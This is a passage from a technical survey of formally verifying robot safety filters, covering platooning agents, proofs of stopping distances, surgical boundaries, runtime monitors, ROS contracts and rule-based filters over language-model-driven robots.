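With a threshold of 50 centimetres, a speed of 1 m/s and braking at 2 m/s², the robot must start braking within 0.25 seconds of the last scan that showed a clear path. A timeout of 200 milliseconds leaves 50 milliseconds for the last report to reach the override, the override's timer to detect that reports have stopped, and the motors to respond.

*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) combines AJPF with Uppaal. In a platoon, vehicles automatically follow a lead vehicle driven by a professional. Each following vehicle has a Gwendolen agent that handles joining and leaving. To join in the middle, the agent asks the leader for permission, and the leader tells another vehicle to open a gap of about 17 metres. Once the leader agrees, the joining vehicle's driver changes lane by hand. Automatic speed control then closes the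 distance to the vehicle in front, and automatic steering takes over when that distance is less than 20 metres.

AJPF checked what each agent decides. One property was that a vehicle that never believes the leader has agreed never starts to change lane. Uppaal checked timing and coordination between vehicles. Each tool used a simplified version of whatever the other one examined in detail. For a single vehicle, let A be the agent program, V the vehicle and C the communication system. V′ and C′ are versions without clocks, and A′ reduces the agent to its inputs and outputs. The theorem that joins the results then says:

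- if V′, A and C′ together satisfy the agent property, and
- V, A′ and C together satisfy the timing property, then
- V, A and C together satisfy both.

The first step works because removing the clocks only adds possible runs. For example, a message that had to arrive within three seconds now only has to arrive eventually. Anything true of every run of the untimed model is therefore also true of every run of the timed one. The second step works because the agent programs contain no timing of their own, so replacing A with A′ doesn't change when anything happens.

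The theorem requires each formula to be about either beliefs or deadlines. The formula "Within five seconds, the agent believes it may join" mixes the two, so it isn't allowed. An engineer who wanted a deadline for the Safe-ROS agent could avoid this problem by measuring the time from when the percept arrives to when the stop message leaves, since both events are visible from outside the agent.

Kamali and colleagues also assume that an agent's internal computation is fast enough to ignore. This is reasonable for manoeuvres that take about a minute. It would be risky for a stop with a time limit of 0.1 seconds, because a Java program can pause while it reclaims memory. The timed model would need an upper limit on the agent's computing time, supported by measurements.

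The Uppaal model had a leader and three following vehicles. The assumed times were 20 seconds to change lane and 10 seconds each to adjust the spacing and to close up, all give or take five seconds. Uppaal checked that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds and leaving between 30 and 50. The stated durations for joining add up to only 30 to 70 seconds, so anyone relying on the bounds would need to look in the automata for the remaining time. Uppaal took less than three seconds to check its properties, whereas AJPF took around 12 hours to verify the agent.

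The researchers built the Uppaal model by hand. To check that it matched the agent program, they extracted untimed formulas from the automata and verified them on the program. They had to leave out the procedures for late messages, which would maintain the platoon after a recoverable delay and dissolve it after an unrecoverable one, because AJPF failed to verify any property with them included. They also left the vehicles' speed and steering to standard control engineering methods, so the study bounds how long manoeuvres take but doesn't prove that a vehicle can brake in time. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) added reasoning about the stretch of road each vehicle needs to operate safely and the stretch it plans to move into.

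### Proving the motion safe

The stopping-distance equation describes a single stop, but a filter makes decisions repeatedly as the robot speeds up, slows down and turns. Differential dynamic logic can be used to prove safety for all these decisions and the motion between them. It describes the robot with a hybrid program, which combines ordinary program steps with differential equations for movement.

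*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) uses this logic to verify a model of the dynamic window approach, in which the robot considers only movements that let it stop before the nearest obstacle. The move_base node in Safe-ROS uses a planner of this type, but the proof covers the model, not that planner's code.

A version of their first model for a robot driving straight at an obstacle looks like this, where d is the gap, v the speed and a the acceleration:

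```
( ( a := -b
  ∪ ?(v = 0); a := 0
  ∪ ?safe; a := A );
  t := 0;
  { d' = -v, v' = a, t' = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε }
)*
```

The symbol ∪ marks a choice. The robot may always brake, may stay still if it has stopped, and may accelerate if the test `safe` succeeds. The line in braces describes what happens as time passes: the gap shrinks at speed v and the speed changes at rate a, for at most ε seconds before the next decision. The condition v ≥ 0 prevents the brakes from pushing the robot backwards. The star repeats everything any number of times.

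In the model, the robot can take any permitted option, so the proof has to cover all of them. It therefore applies to any planner whose choices pass the test.

The time ε covers sensing, computation and actuator delay, like T above. The test has to allow for a robot that accelerates at rate A during all of that time. In ε seconds it covers εv + Aε²/2 and reaches the speed v + Aε. It then has to brake from this higher speed. Adding the two distances gives the test:

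safe: d > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

With A = 0, the right-hand side is the stopping distance from before. With A = 1 m/s², the highest speed at which the five-centimetre rule suffices falls from 0.29 to 0.21 m/s, unless the robot is already at its top speed.

The theorem has the form

start → [program] d > 0,

where [program] means "after every possible run of the program". Since a run can end at any moment, this covers the whole journey. The proof uses this loop invariant:

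d > v²/(2b).

In words, the robot always has room to stop. If it starts at rest, this holds at the start as long as the robot isn't touching the obstacle. Each of the three choices then needs its own argument.

1. **Braking.** The gap shrinks at rate v. The braking distance v²/(2b) also shrinks at rate v, because its derivative is v·(−b)/b. The difference between them stays the same, so it stays positive.
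2. **Staying still.** Neither the gap nor the speed changes.
3. **Accelerating.** After t seconds, the gap is d − vt − At²/2 and the speed is v + At. The invariant still holds if d > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(At²/2 + vt). The right-hand side is largest at t = ε, and the test has already established the inequality for that case.

The braking distance is never negative, so the invariant implies d > 0 and the robot never hits the obstacle.

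In the full model, the robot drives along circular arcs on a flat floor and may choose any steering within its limits. The obstacle's position is arbitrary, so the result covers every obstacle. Curved motion is harder to solve exactly, so the proof shows instead that the robot stays inside a square around its last position. The researchers used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid programs. It carried out 85% of the proof steps automatically, but people had to supply the invariants.

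A Safe-ROS filter could use this result by supplying too_close whenever the test `safe` fails. It would then have to make the robot brake at a rate of at least b. A zero-velocity command does this only if the motor controller responds by braking that hard.

Mitsch and colleagues also calculate distances for particular robots. A robot moving at 1 m/s, with acceleration and braking of 1 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.05 seconds, may accelerate only if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.61 metres away. For this robot, the braking rate affects the required distance much more than the acceleration does. Doubling the braking rate reduces the distance to 0.33 metres, while doubling the acceleration raises it only to 0.66 metres.

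### Moving obstacles and imperfect hardware

No robot can guarantee that nothing will ever run into it. For moving obstacles, Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove passive safety, which means that no collision happens while the robot is moving. The obstacles may turn and change speed at will, but the theorem assumes that they never exceed a known speed V. An obstacle can approach throughout the reaction and the braking, so without acceleration the robot needs an additional

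V(T + v/b).

A robot that accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² may approach a stationary obstacle 25 centimetres away at up to 0.61 m/s. If obstacles can move at 1 m/s, the limit falls to 0.12 m/s. Anyone who uses the paper's numbers should recalculate the safe distances for moving obstacles, because the printed table repeats some from the stationary case. For a robot travelling at 1 m/s, the table gives 0.61 metres, but the paper's formula gives 1.70 metres.

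Three more theorems allow for errors in the robot's position, its speed reading and its actuators. Each replaces a number in the safety test with its worst possible value. The table applies such allowances to the five-centimetre rule one at a time, assuming a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a braking rate of 2 m/s².

| Allowance | Change to the calculation | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.29 m/s |
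| Position wrong by up to 3 cm | Add 3 cm to the distance needed | 0.15 m/s |
| Speed reading up to 0.05 m/s too low | Add 0.05 m/s to the reading | A reading of 0.24 m/s |
| Brakes may reach only half their usual rate | Replace b with b/2 | 0.23 m/s |
| Obstacles may approach at 1 m/s | Add V(T + v/b) to the distance needed | None |

The last row has no safe speed because the obstacle alone covers 10 centimetres before the robot starts to brake. Five centimetres is therefore far too small a threshold around people. Benjumea and colleagues moved obstacles during their laboratory tests, but those tests can't be compared with this limit without the obstacles' speeds.

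The theorems need firm limits on every error. If an engineer uses a limit that holds only 95% of the time, the guarantee becomes probabilistic too. The theorems also don't cover obstacles that the sensor misses completely, such as a thin cable that never appears in the scan, because no limit on the position error can account for them. For a limited field of view, the paper restricts the robot to curves on which it can stop inside the area it can currently see. This helps with a blind spot behind the robot, but not with a cable in front of it that the sensor misses.

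Passive safety also permits the robot to stop where an approaching vehicle can no longer avoid it. A stronger property, passive friendly safety, keeps enough space for the other vehicle to react and brake. If its reaction time is at most τ and its braking rate is at least b₀, the robot must leave an additional

τV + V²/(2b₀).

A robot that never moves would satisfy all these safety theorems, so Mitsch and colleagues also prove that a robot can reach its destination. In the simplest case, the robot has to stop within a distance Δ of a waypoint on a straight path, which it can do if its approach speed v satisfies vε + v²/(2b) < 2Δ. At 0.5 m/s, with the reaction time and braking rate used above, the inspection robot would need a stopping region at least 11.3 centimetres long. The theorem assumes no obstacles on the way, because an obstacle that kept moving into the robot's path could stop it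 from ever arriving.

### A boundary for a surgical tool

Reaction time can also undermine a controller that slows down gradually. In *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software*, Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides (2013) studied an experimental robot for surgery at the base of the skull. The surgeon and the robot both hold the tool, and the robot moves it in response to the surgeon's force. Before the operation, the surgical team defines a flat boundary that the tool must not cross. The tool moves freely until it is within a distance D of the boundary, where the robot scales down the tool's speed towards the boundary in proportion to the remaining distance.

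Their first model is one-dimensional. If p is the distance to the boundary and the surgeon's push would normally move the tool towards it at speed s, the tool in the slow zone moves according to

p′ = −s·p/D.

The closer the tool gets, the slower it moves, so it never reaches the boundary. KeYmaera proved this version safe automatically once the researchers had supplied an invariant. But the model assumes that the software adjusts the speed continuously. A real controller sets a speed and keeps it until the next update, ε seconds later. Starting from p, the tool then covers s·p·ε/D, which is more than p if

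sε > D.

Suppose the surgeon's push would move the tool at 100 millimetres per second and the slow zone is 4 millimetres wide. The tool could then cross the boundary if the controller took longer than 40 milliseconds to update. The proof of the first model can't reveal this, because that model contains no delay.

Kouskoulas and colleagues therefore added a clock, a limit on the time between updates, a force that changes during each interval, and a second dimension. The new controller must predict whether the tool will cross the boundary before the next update. This depends on the tool's position, velocity and acceleration, which the researchers divided into seven cases. They proved the controller safe in all seven. The proof has 1,582 steps in 163 branches, and a standard laptop took 19 minutes to check it.

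The verified controller was a simplified version of the robot's. The researchers write that more advanced control was necessary, and they later proved a redesigned algorithm safe for any number of flat boundaries in three dimensions. The simplified proof also assumes that the electronics beneath the software respond quickly and accurately enough that their errors don't matter. A slow motor could invalidate this assumption, just as a slow update could invalidate the first model.

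### Checking that the robot still fits the model

A proof about motion applies to a robot only if the robot behaves like the model. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, a method for checking this while the robot runs. It turns a verified model into a runtime monitor in four steps.

1. The engineer takes one pass through the loop of the verified model.
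2. For each variable x, the monitor will have two readings, the previous value x and the current value x⁺. The question is whether some run of the model leads from the previous readings to the current ones.
3. A theorem prover converts this question into ordinary arithmetic on the readings. It does so before the robot is deployed, because the original model contains free choices and differential equations, which would be slow to evaluate during operation.
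4. The robot evaluates the arithmetic at regular intervals. If the answer is no, it takes a fail-safe action such as stopping.

The conversion is itself a proof. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) reports that ModelPlex's central theorem guarantees that the resulting checks preserve the model's safety, and it extends the method to systems whose sensors can't observe the full state.

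The monitor that Mitsch and colleagues derived from their model with moving obstacles checks that the measured speed of obstacles is at most V. It also checks that the controller either brakes fully, stays still if the robot has stopped, or chooses an acceleration within the physical limits when the obstacle is far enough away. This last check is a safety filter for an unverified planner, and its threshold comes from the proof instead of someone's judgement. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* compares such monitors to those in the Simplex architecture, except that they also check whether the machine and its surroundings fit the model.

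A monitor can detect weak brakes, but it can't always prevent a collision. If the robot brakes from speed v, the model predicts a speed of v − bt after t seconds. With b = 2 m/s², a robot that starts at 1 m/s should have slowed to 0.8 m/s after 0.1 seconds. If its speed is still 0.95 m/s, it is braking at only 0.5 m/s² and will need 1 metre to stop instead of 25 centimetres. The monitor can detect this within 0.1 seconds, but if a barrel is 30 centimetres away, the robot will still hit it, because it is already braking as hard as it can. The check is much more useful during ordinary stops, when there is plenty of room and weak brakes can be a reason to end the mission.

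A monitor of this kind lets the control code remain unverified; the alternative is to prove the code itself. Mitsch and colleagues describe how Täubig, Frese and colleagues (2012) used Isabelle to prove that a C program correctly implements a specification of the dynamic window algorithm. The argument that the algorithm keeps a moving robot safe was on paper only. Mitsch and colleagues consider the two results complementary, since their own proof covers the algorithm and the motion but not the code. An engineer combining them for one robot would have to show that both use the same safety test, with the same braking rate and reaction time.

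## Joining the verified parts and watching their assumptions

Suppose two engineers each verify half of a stop system. The first proves that the agent sends one stop message whenever an obstacle comes close. The second proves that the override holds the robot still while stop messages keep arriving, and forwards the planner's commands again after 100 milliseconds without one. Both proofs are correct, but the robot still drives into a barrel, because the agent sends only one stop message and the override holds the robot for only 100 milliseconds after it.

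The second engineer assumed that stop messages repeat for as long as the danger lasts, but the first engineer's proof doesn't establish this. Assume-guarantee reasoning finds such gaps by requiring whoever joins two components to prove that the guarantees in the first one's contract imply the assumptions in the second's.

### The rule for joining contracts

*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* gives rules for joining ROS nodes. In the simplest, the output of one node is the input of the next. Write asm for a node's assumption, gua for its guarantee, i for its input and o for its output. For two nodes the rule needs four premises:

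- asm₁(i₁) → F gua₁(o₁)
- asm₂(i₂) → F gua₂(o₂)
- o₁ = i₂
- gua₁(o₁) → asm₂(i₂)

The conclusion is asm₁(i₁) → F gua₂(o₂).

To see why, suppose the first node receives an input that meets its assumption. It eventually produces an output that meets its guarantee, and that output becomes the second node's input. By the last premise, this input meets the second node's assumption, so the second node eventually meets its own guarantee. The two uses of "eventually" merge into one, so the conclusion has no deadline. If the nodes had deadlines k₁ and k₂, the pair would have the deadline k₁ + k₂.

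Other rules cover a node that feeds several others and a node that needs several inputs. The rule for several inputs assumes that each output persists once a node has produced it, so that all the inputs are available at the same time. This is risky for sensor data, because a scan from two seconds ago would still count as available.

The easily overlooked premise o₁ = i₂ requires the connection between two programs to deliver exactly what the first one sent. An engineer who doubts this can treat the connection as a third component with its own contract, such as "every message arrives within 20 milliseconds and in order". The assumption is still unproved, but it is now explicit, so the engineer can test or monitor it.

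### From percept to motor

Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that without compositional guarantees, they can claim less about the safety of the whole system. Applying the rule to each connection between parts of Safe-ROS shows what is missing.

| Joint | What the first side provides | What the second side needs | What remains assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan to agent | The Java program adds too_close if the smallest distance is below 0.05 | The agent believes too_close whenever an obstacle is near | The scan is recent and shows the obstacle |
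| Agent to Java program | The agent eventually believes stopped | The Java program receives the action stop_moving | The agent performs the action as well as recording the belief |
| Java program to override | The Java program publishes true | The override receives true | The bridge delivers the message in time and in order |
| Override to motors | Every velocity command after a stop request becomes zero | The motors receive zero and nothing else | Another velocity command arrives, and no other program can reach the motors |
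| Motors to standstill | The motors receive zero | The robot brakes at the rate used in the stopping-distance proof | The motor controller brakes that hard |

The second connection between the verified parts fails as published, because AJPF checked a belief rather than an action. A result about the stop_moving action would establish the connection, since the printed Java code publishes true whenever it receives that action.

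The printed code creates a new publisher each time it sends a stop message. In ROS, subscribers need a moment to connect to a new publisher, so the first message can get lost unless the bridge holds it until they have connected. The agent may send only one message per obstacle, so an engineer should separately test whether the first stop message after start-up is delivered.

Message order matters once stops and all-clears travel over the same link. If the filter reports an all-clear and then danger, but the messages arrive in reverse, the override treats the all-clear as the latest report. Numbering the messages solves this, provided the override ignores any message with a lower number than the last one it accepted. That rule belongs in the override's contract, where Dafny can check it.

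### Commands that bypass the filter

The override protects the robot only if every motor command passes through it, a condition that Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. In Safe-ROS, the override reads the planner's commands from /cmd_vel, so the motor driver must subscribe to a different topic. Drivers often use /cmd_vel by default. If this one did, the planner's commands would reach the motors directly as well as through the override, and during a stop the motors would receive a mixture of driving commands and zeros.

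A joystick program, a forgotten test script or a second navigation package could cause the same problem by publishing directly to the motors' topic. The control topic, /gwendolen_control, needs protection too, because the Dafny model doesn't check who sent the false message that clears a stop.

ROS can list the publishers and subscribers of every topic, so a start-up script can compare the list with the one the engineer expects. Nodes can also join later, so a monitor has to repeat the check while the robot runs. Wiring the motor controller only to a processor that runs the override creates a stronger, physical barrier, because software on the planner's computer can then reach the motors only through the override. The separate processors that Benjumea and colleagues want for a final deployment would make this possible.

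### Contracts for a robot in a nuclear store

*A Compositional Approach* also introduces the ROS Contract Language (RCL). For each node, an engineer writes a contract listing the inputs and outputs, the ROS topics that carry them, and the node's assumptions and guarantees in first-order logic, which has "for all" and "there exists". The contract guides the choice of verification method for that node, but no tool proves that what was verified matches the contract exactly.

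The researchers applied RCL to a simulated Jackal rover that measures radiation at 12 waypoints in a nuclear waste store and returns to the entrance if the level is too high. They reduced the rover's software to four nodes.

| Node | Guarantee in brief | How the researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | It gives one estimated position | Code review |
| Navigation | It reports arrival when the estimated position matches the commanded one | 47 runs in simulation |
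| Radiation sensor | It labels readings from 0 to below 120 green, from 120 to below 250 orange, and higher ones red | Proof by hand |
| Agent | It inspects each waypoint, moves to the next, and returns to the entrance if the label is orange or red | Model checking with AJPF |

The agent's only assumption is that the radiation label is green, orange or red. The sensor node gives one of these labels to every non-negative reading, so its guarantee implies the agent's assumption. From this, the researchers derive that the agent's guarantee eventually holds in the joined system if the robot has a single estimated position and the reading isn't negative.

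This conclusion is only as strong as the evidence for each node. In the navigation tests, the rover stopped 21.4 centimetres from its goal on average and 43 centimetres away at worst. The researchers accepted the node because they had set a tolerance of 25 centimetres along each axis, but the worst run exceeded the distance of about 35 centimetres that this allows. That run may still satisfy the contract, because the contract refers to the rover's estimated position and the tests measured its real one. An engineer who needs the real position for a safety distance would have to add a limit on the estimation error.

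Deriving properties upwards from contracts also produces only what the contracts imply, which may not be what the engineer needs. The researchers tried their rules on another rover and showed only that it recharges fully when required. An earlier study of that rover had started from the requirement that the battery never runs out and proved it from the components' contracts. For a safety filter, it's better to start from the hazard and work out which contracts would exclude it.

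### One contract, two tools

If a system-level argument uses only a node's contract, an engineer can replace the node with any other that meets the same contract. To demonstrate this, *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* verifies the rover's decision-making twice, once as a Gwendolen agent and once as a Dafny program.

For the Gwendolen version, the researchers translated the contract into AJPF's property language, which has no "for all", so a statement about every waypoint became a separate formula for each one. They also replaced coordinates with waypoint numbers, because the language handles decimal numbers poorly. One translation was too weak. The agent's `inspect` action doesn't name a waypoint, so a formula that required an inspection at waypoint 4 would become true when the robot inspected waypoint 5. The researchers added a second version based on the agent's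 beliefs about what it had inspected.

Dafny handles "for all" directly, but it requires proof that every loop ends, so the researchers added a counter that ends the loop after at most ten passes. Dafny proved the program's postconditions automatically.

The two versions are less interchangeable than they appear. The agent outputs a single command. One of its guarantees requires that command to be to inspect whenever the robot is at a waypoint it hasn't inspected, and another requires it to be to return to the entrance whenever radiation is orange or red. No single command satisfies both guarantees when the robot is at an uninspected waypoint with orange or red radiation.

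Neither tool reported this clash, because each version avoids it in a different way. The AJPF formula requires an inspection only if the agent believes there is no danger. The Dafny method returns a list of commands, and its postconditions only require the list to contain both commands, in either order. For ordinary movement, the Dafny version also accepts a move to any waypoint, whereas the contract requires the next one. A realizability check on the contract could have found the clash before anyone wrote either program.

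The comparison still helps with choosing a tool.

| Question | Gwendolen with AJPF | Dafny |
|---|---|---|
| Can the verified program run on the robot? | Yes, through a bridge to ROS; the Java code around the agent remains unverified | Only after translation, by hand or with Dafny's compiler, plus an unverified layer for ROS messages |
| What inputs suit it? | A few yes-or-no percepts | Numbers, lists and records of any size |
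| Can the number of waypoints vary? | No, the model must be finite | Yes, with small changes to the program |
| What properties suit it? | Properties of whole runs, such as "eventually" | Properties of a single call, and invariants |
| When is it the better choice? | When rules compete or events can arrive in any order | When the component calculates, compares or replaces values |

A filter with both kinds of work can use both tools, as Safe-ROS does. The engineer must then prove the joint between them.

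### Monitoring what the proofs assume

A proof made before deployment can't establish that a sensor will keep working or that a message will arrive. Runtime monitors can check such assumptions during operation, much as ModelPlex checks whether a robot still moves as its model predicts.

The RCL tool, Vanda, generates monitors automatically, but only from guarantees. The researchers argue that if one node's guarantee implies the next node's assumption, monitoring both would duplicate work. This is reasonable for connections between nodes, but it leaves out assumptions about the outside world, which the researchers acknowledge may need their own monitors.

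The rover's radiation sensor shows why assumptions need monitoring as well as guarantees. Its contract assumes that readings are never negative, but its program labels every reading below 120 green. If a broken sensor returns −1 as an error code, the program labels it green and the rover carries on. A monitor of the sensor's guarantee would not raise an alarm, because the guarantee covers only readings of zero or more. A monitor of the assumption would only need to check whether the reading is below zero.

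For Safe-ROS, four checks would cover most of the assumptions in the chain:

- The latest scan is recent and contains plausible distances.
- Every stop that the agent issues reaches the override within the time allowed.
- Only the override publishes on the motors' topic.
- The wheels slow down at the expected rate after a zero command.

The second check needs information from inside the agent. The researchers who monitored the rover had the same problem, so they added code that published some of the agent's beliefs on a ROS topic for the monitors to read.

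Vanda's monitors run in the ROSMonitoring framework, where a generated ROS node intercepts messages and passes them to a separate program, called an oracle, which evaluates the property. In logging mode, the monitor only records messages for later analysis, while in filtering mode it waits for the oracle's verdict before forwarding each message.

The choice of mode affects safety because if a filtering monitor sits on the stop topic and its oracle hangs, the stop never reaches the override. Stop messages should therefore go directly to the override, with a monitor listening alongside. Filtering is better suited to commands that start an action, because losing one usually leaves the robot where it is.

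### Stopping an action in ROS 2

Robots often receive commands, such as "drive to the next room", that take much longer to carry out than a single velocity message. ROS 2, the successor to ROS, handles these as actions. A client sends a goal to a server, which accepts or rejects it. The server publishes feedback while it works on the goal and returns a result at the end. The client can also send a cancel request.

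An action consists of three request-and-reply services and two topics, linked by an identifier for each goal. Earlier versions of ROSMonitoring could intercept these channels separately, but they didn't connect the messages that belonged to the same goal. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extends the framework to connect them. An engineer lists the action, its clients and its servers in a configuration file, and the tool generates the monitor and redirects those nodes' messages through it. A client missing from the file could still bypass the monitor by sending goals directly to the server.

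When a message violates a property, the right response depends on how far the action has progressed. If the client has only requested the action, the monitor can block the request from reaching the server and reply that the goal was rejected. Without that reply, the client would keep waiting.

Once the server has accepted the goal, the monitor can no longer stop the robot by blocking messages. Feedback messages only report progress to the client, so the robot keeps driving if the monitor suppresses them. The monitor must instead send the server a cancellation request with the goal's identifier. Even then, the robot stops only if the server carries out the request, and the server is usually the unverified navigation software. Cancelling a goal therefore cannot replace an override that sends zero velocity to the motors.

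Paltrinieri and Ferrando tested the extension on a simulated Husky mobile base with a robotic arm. One software package controls the driving and another plans the arm's movements, and neither knows whether the other's current activity makes its own next step unsafe. The monitor enforced three rules:

- G (nav_request → (arm_stowed ∨ arm_carry))
- G (arm_request → ¬navigation_active)
- G (gripper_open_request → ¬navigation_active)

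The robot may start driving only with its arm folded or in a carrying position, and it must reject new arm movements and requests to open the gripper while it drives. In the first scenario, the robot received a request to unfold its arm during a five-metre drive. The arm moved when there was no monitor, but with the monitor it stayed folded and the robot continued to its destination. In the second, the robot received a request to open the gripper while carrying a box. It dropped the box without the monitor but held on to it with the monitor.

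The three rules still allow the robot to drive while its arm unfolds. Suppose a request to unfold the arm arrives while the robot is stationary, and a request to drive follows a few milliseconds later. The arm has barely moved, so its joints still match the folded position and the first rule permits driving. The second rule blocks only new arm requests, and this one came earlier. A fourth rule would close the gap:

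G (nav_request → ¬arm_active).

The monitor would not cover every hazard. Paltrinieri and Ferrando point out that a robot may still be holding a fixed handle after its grasping action has finished, when no arm action is active. They suggest combining the monitor with a model of the robot's physical state.

Tests of the monitor's overhead used very short actions that calculate Fibonacci numbers. The oracle approved every message without evaluating a property, so the measured overhead comes only from interception and communication. The tests covered 7,600 workload combinations, each repeated five times with and without the monitor. The median slowdown was 6.5 times. In the heaviest test, 400 actions took 8.8 seconds with the monitor and 0.9 seconds without it.

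The slowdown factor would be much lower for an action that lasts a minute, so the added time per action is more informative. The median was 5.5 milliseconds for the shortest actions and 16.8 milliseconds for the longest, which produced more and larger messages. Even the shortest action involves at least four checked messages, so each check added less than 1.4 milliseconds on average, which is small compared with a 200-millisecond limit on reaction time.

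These delays are medians, but a safety argument needs the longest delay. The monitor sends all its messages to the oracle one at a time over a single connection, and the tests ran only one goal at a time, so they don't show how long an urgent message might wait behind others. *A Compositional Approach* reports negligible overhead for its rover, but its monitors only observed messages, without holding them for a verdict.

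### From hazard analysis to monitor

*A Verification Methodology for Safety Assurance of RAS* (Adam, Anisi and Ribeiro, 2025) follows one robot from its first hazard analysis to monitoring in the field. The robot drives along rows of strawberry plants and treats them with ultraviolet light, which can injure people's eyes. In one critical scenario from the paper, the robot fails to detect a person entering the danger zone while it moves between rows.

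After rating the risks and proposing responses, they built a probabilistic model of the robot, its detection system and the people nearby. They used it to calculate the probability that someone would be exposed to the light, and found that the detection system needed to be at least 70% accurate. It reached 94% in laboratory tests.

The safety controller has five rules, which depend on how close a person is and whether they have been trained to work near the robot.

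| Rule | Person | Zone | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Trained | Green | Sound an alert |
| R2 | Untrained | Green | Sound an alert and slow down |
| R3 | Trained | Yellow | Sound an alert and slow down |
| R4 | Untrained | Yellow | Turn off the light and stop |
| R5 | Either | Red | Turn off the light and stop |

Adam and colleagues modelled the controller in RoboChart, a language for describing robot software as state machines. They wrote the rules as a second, more abstract process, which served as the specification. They then used the model checker FDR to check whether the controller can ever behave in a way that the specification forbids, which is called a refinement check. The specification includes a deadline of two time units for every response, which AJPF's property language couldn't express. Someone still has to decide how many milliseconds a time unit represents and show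 that the robot's software meets the deadline.

The refinement check assumes that the detection system has classified the person correctly. If the system mistakes an untrained person in the yellow zone for a trained one, the controller correctly applies R3, and the robot slows down but leaves its light on, whereas R4 would have turned it off. Such errors belong in the probabilistic model, so the safety argument needs both models and a reason to believe that they describe the same robot. Treating everyone as untrained would remove the danger from this mistake, but the robot would stop more often.

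The monitors come from a third description, which Adam and colleagues wrote as properties in FRET. The tool Ogma turned these properties into C code for ROS 2. The monitors don't depend on the RoboChart model, so they can catch errors in it. But if an engineer changes a rule in either the RoboChart model or the FRET properties without updating the other, the monitor will check a different requirement from the one that FDR verified.

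*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) also uses RoboChart, for a nuclear inspection robot. The robot has a safety wrapper that forwards or suppresses commands from an operator or navigator. A monitor converts radiation readings into green, amber or red, and the wrapper checks each command against the current hazard mode. One property requires the robot to adjust its speed immediately when it detects a hazard.

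If the radiation dose passes a critical threshold, this robot halts and waits for someone to retrieve it. The model has no transition out of that state, so the stop is permanent. The Jackal rover instead drives back to the entrance when radiation is high. Halting prevents a robot with damaged electronics from driving unpredictably, but leaves it in the radiation. Driving out limits the exposure, but relies on navigation software that nobody has proved correct. A model checker can verify either design against its own requirements, but deciding which response is safer requires a hazard analysis.

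## Filters over robots driven by language models

Suppose an engineer replaces move_base on the inspection robot with a language model that reads an instruction such as "look at the barrel by the door" and writes the driving commands. The override that Benjumea and colleagues modelled needs no new proof, because its contract covers any command. The stopping distance doesn't change as long as the robot's top speed, reaction time and brakes stay the same.

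Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, put a distance rule between a mobile robot and GPT-4o, a language model that also accepts images. The model can tell the robot to move a given distance, turn or stop. Before a move of distance d, the filter checks the LiDAR reading l(θ) in every direction within an angle r of the robot's heading:

l(θ) − |d| ≥ dist, for every θ from −r to r,

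where dist is the clearance that must remain. With a clearance of 20 centimetres, a move of 50 centimetres needs at least 70 centimetres of free space in each of these directions. GPT-4o also receives the LiDAR data and may misread it, or follow an instruction that an attacker has slipped into its input. Neither affects the check, which uses the readings directly.

Zhang and colleagues chose a fixed rule because it is fast, predictable and easy to explain, and because there is little data on unsafe robot behaviour for training a learned check. They treat every turn as safe, which is reasonable for a round robot turning on the spot but not for one carrying a long pole.

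### Rules about what things are

The rule "Do not mix these chemicals" is harder to enforce. A LiDAR can measure the distance to a bottle but not identify its contents, so a person or another program has to supply that information to the filter. Connecting the symbols in a rule to things in the world is called grounding.

Consider a cleaning robot that must never combine bleach with an acid, because the mixture gives off chlorine gas. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, looks at each container x and assigns it a label L(x). The filter decides whether the robot may pour container a into container b:

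permit(a, b) = ¬conflict(L(a), L(b)),

where two labels conflict if one is "bleach" and the other is "acid". With the four labels bleach, acid, water and unknown, there are 16 ordered pairs. An engineer can check them all and confirm that the filter refuses exactly the two conflicting ones, whatever the main controller proposes.

Now suppose bottle 2 holds a clear, acidic descaler and has lost its sticker. The vision-language model labels it "water", and the main controller proposes pouring the liquid into bottle 1.

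| | Bottle 1 | Bottle 2 | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | bleach | water | No |
| Contents | bleach | acid | Yes |

The filter permits the action, as its specification requires, and the robot produces chlorine gas. The proof is still valid, but it is about labels, while the engineer wanted a result about the true contents C(x). Getting from one to the other takes a further premise:

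conflict(C(a), C(b)) → conflict(L(a), L(b)).

This allows some mistakes. If the model labels water as acid, the filter only refuses a harmless action. But the premise has to hold for every pair of bottles the robot may encounter, and current verification tools can't prove that for a large vision model, so the engineer can only test it.

An error rate from such tests can understate the risk if the main controller may do anything. Suppose the vision model fails to recognise an acid in 1% of photographs, independently each time. A planner that takes another photograph and tries again after every refusal will get permission within 100 attempts with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The filter can prevent this by latching the label, so that a container once labelled as acid keeps that label until a person clears it. A stricter design would let the robot pour only from containers with registered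 barcodes. The premise would then depend on the people who fill and register the bottles.

Even when the grounding is correct, the filter can permit a dangerous action that its rules don't cover. Bleach also gives off toxic gas when mixed with ammonia, and this filter would permit that mixture because nobody listed the pair.

Some distance rules need grounding too. In *CoSMO* (2026), the clearance a robot must keep depends on the type of object. If the rule requires 1 metre for a person and 10 centimetres for a box, and the vision model labels a crouching person as a box, the filter lets the robot get as close as 10 centimetres to the person. Using the largest clearance for everything would remove the dependence on labels, but the robot could no longer get close to a box.

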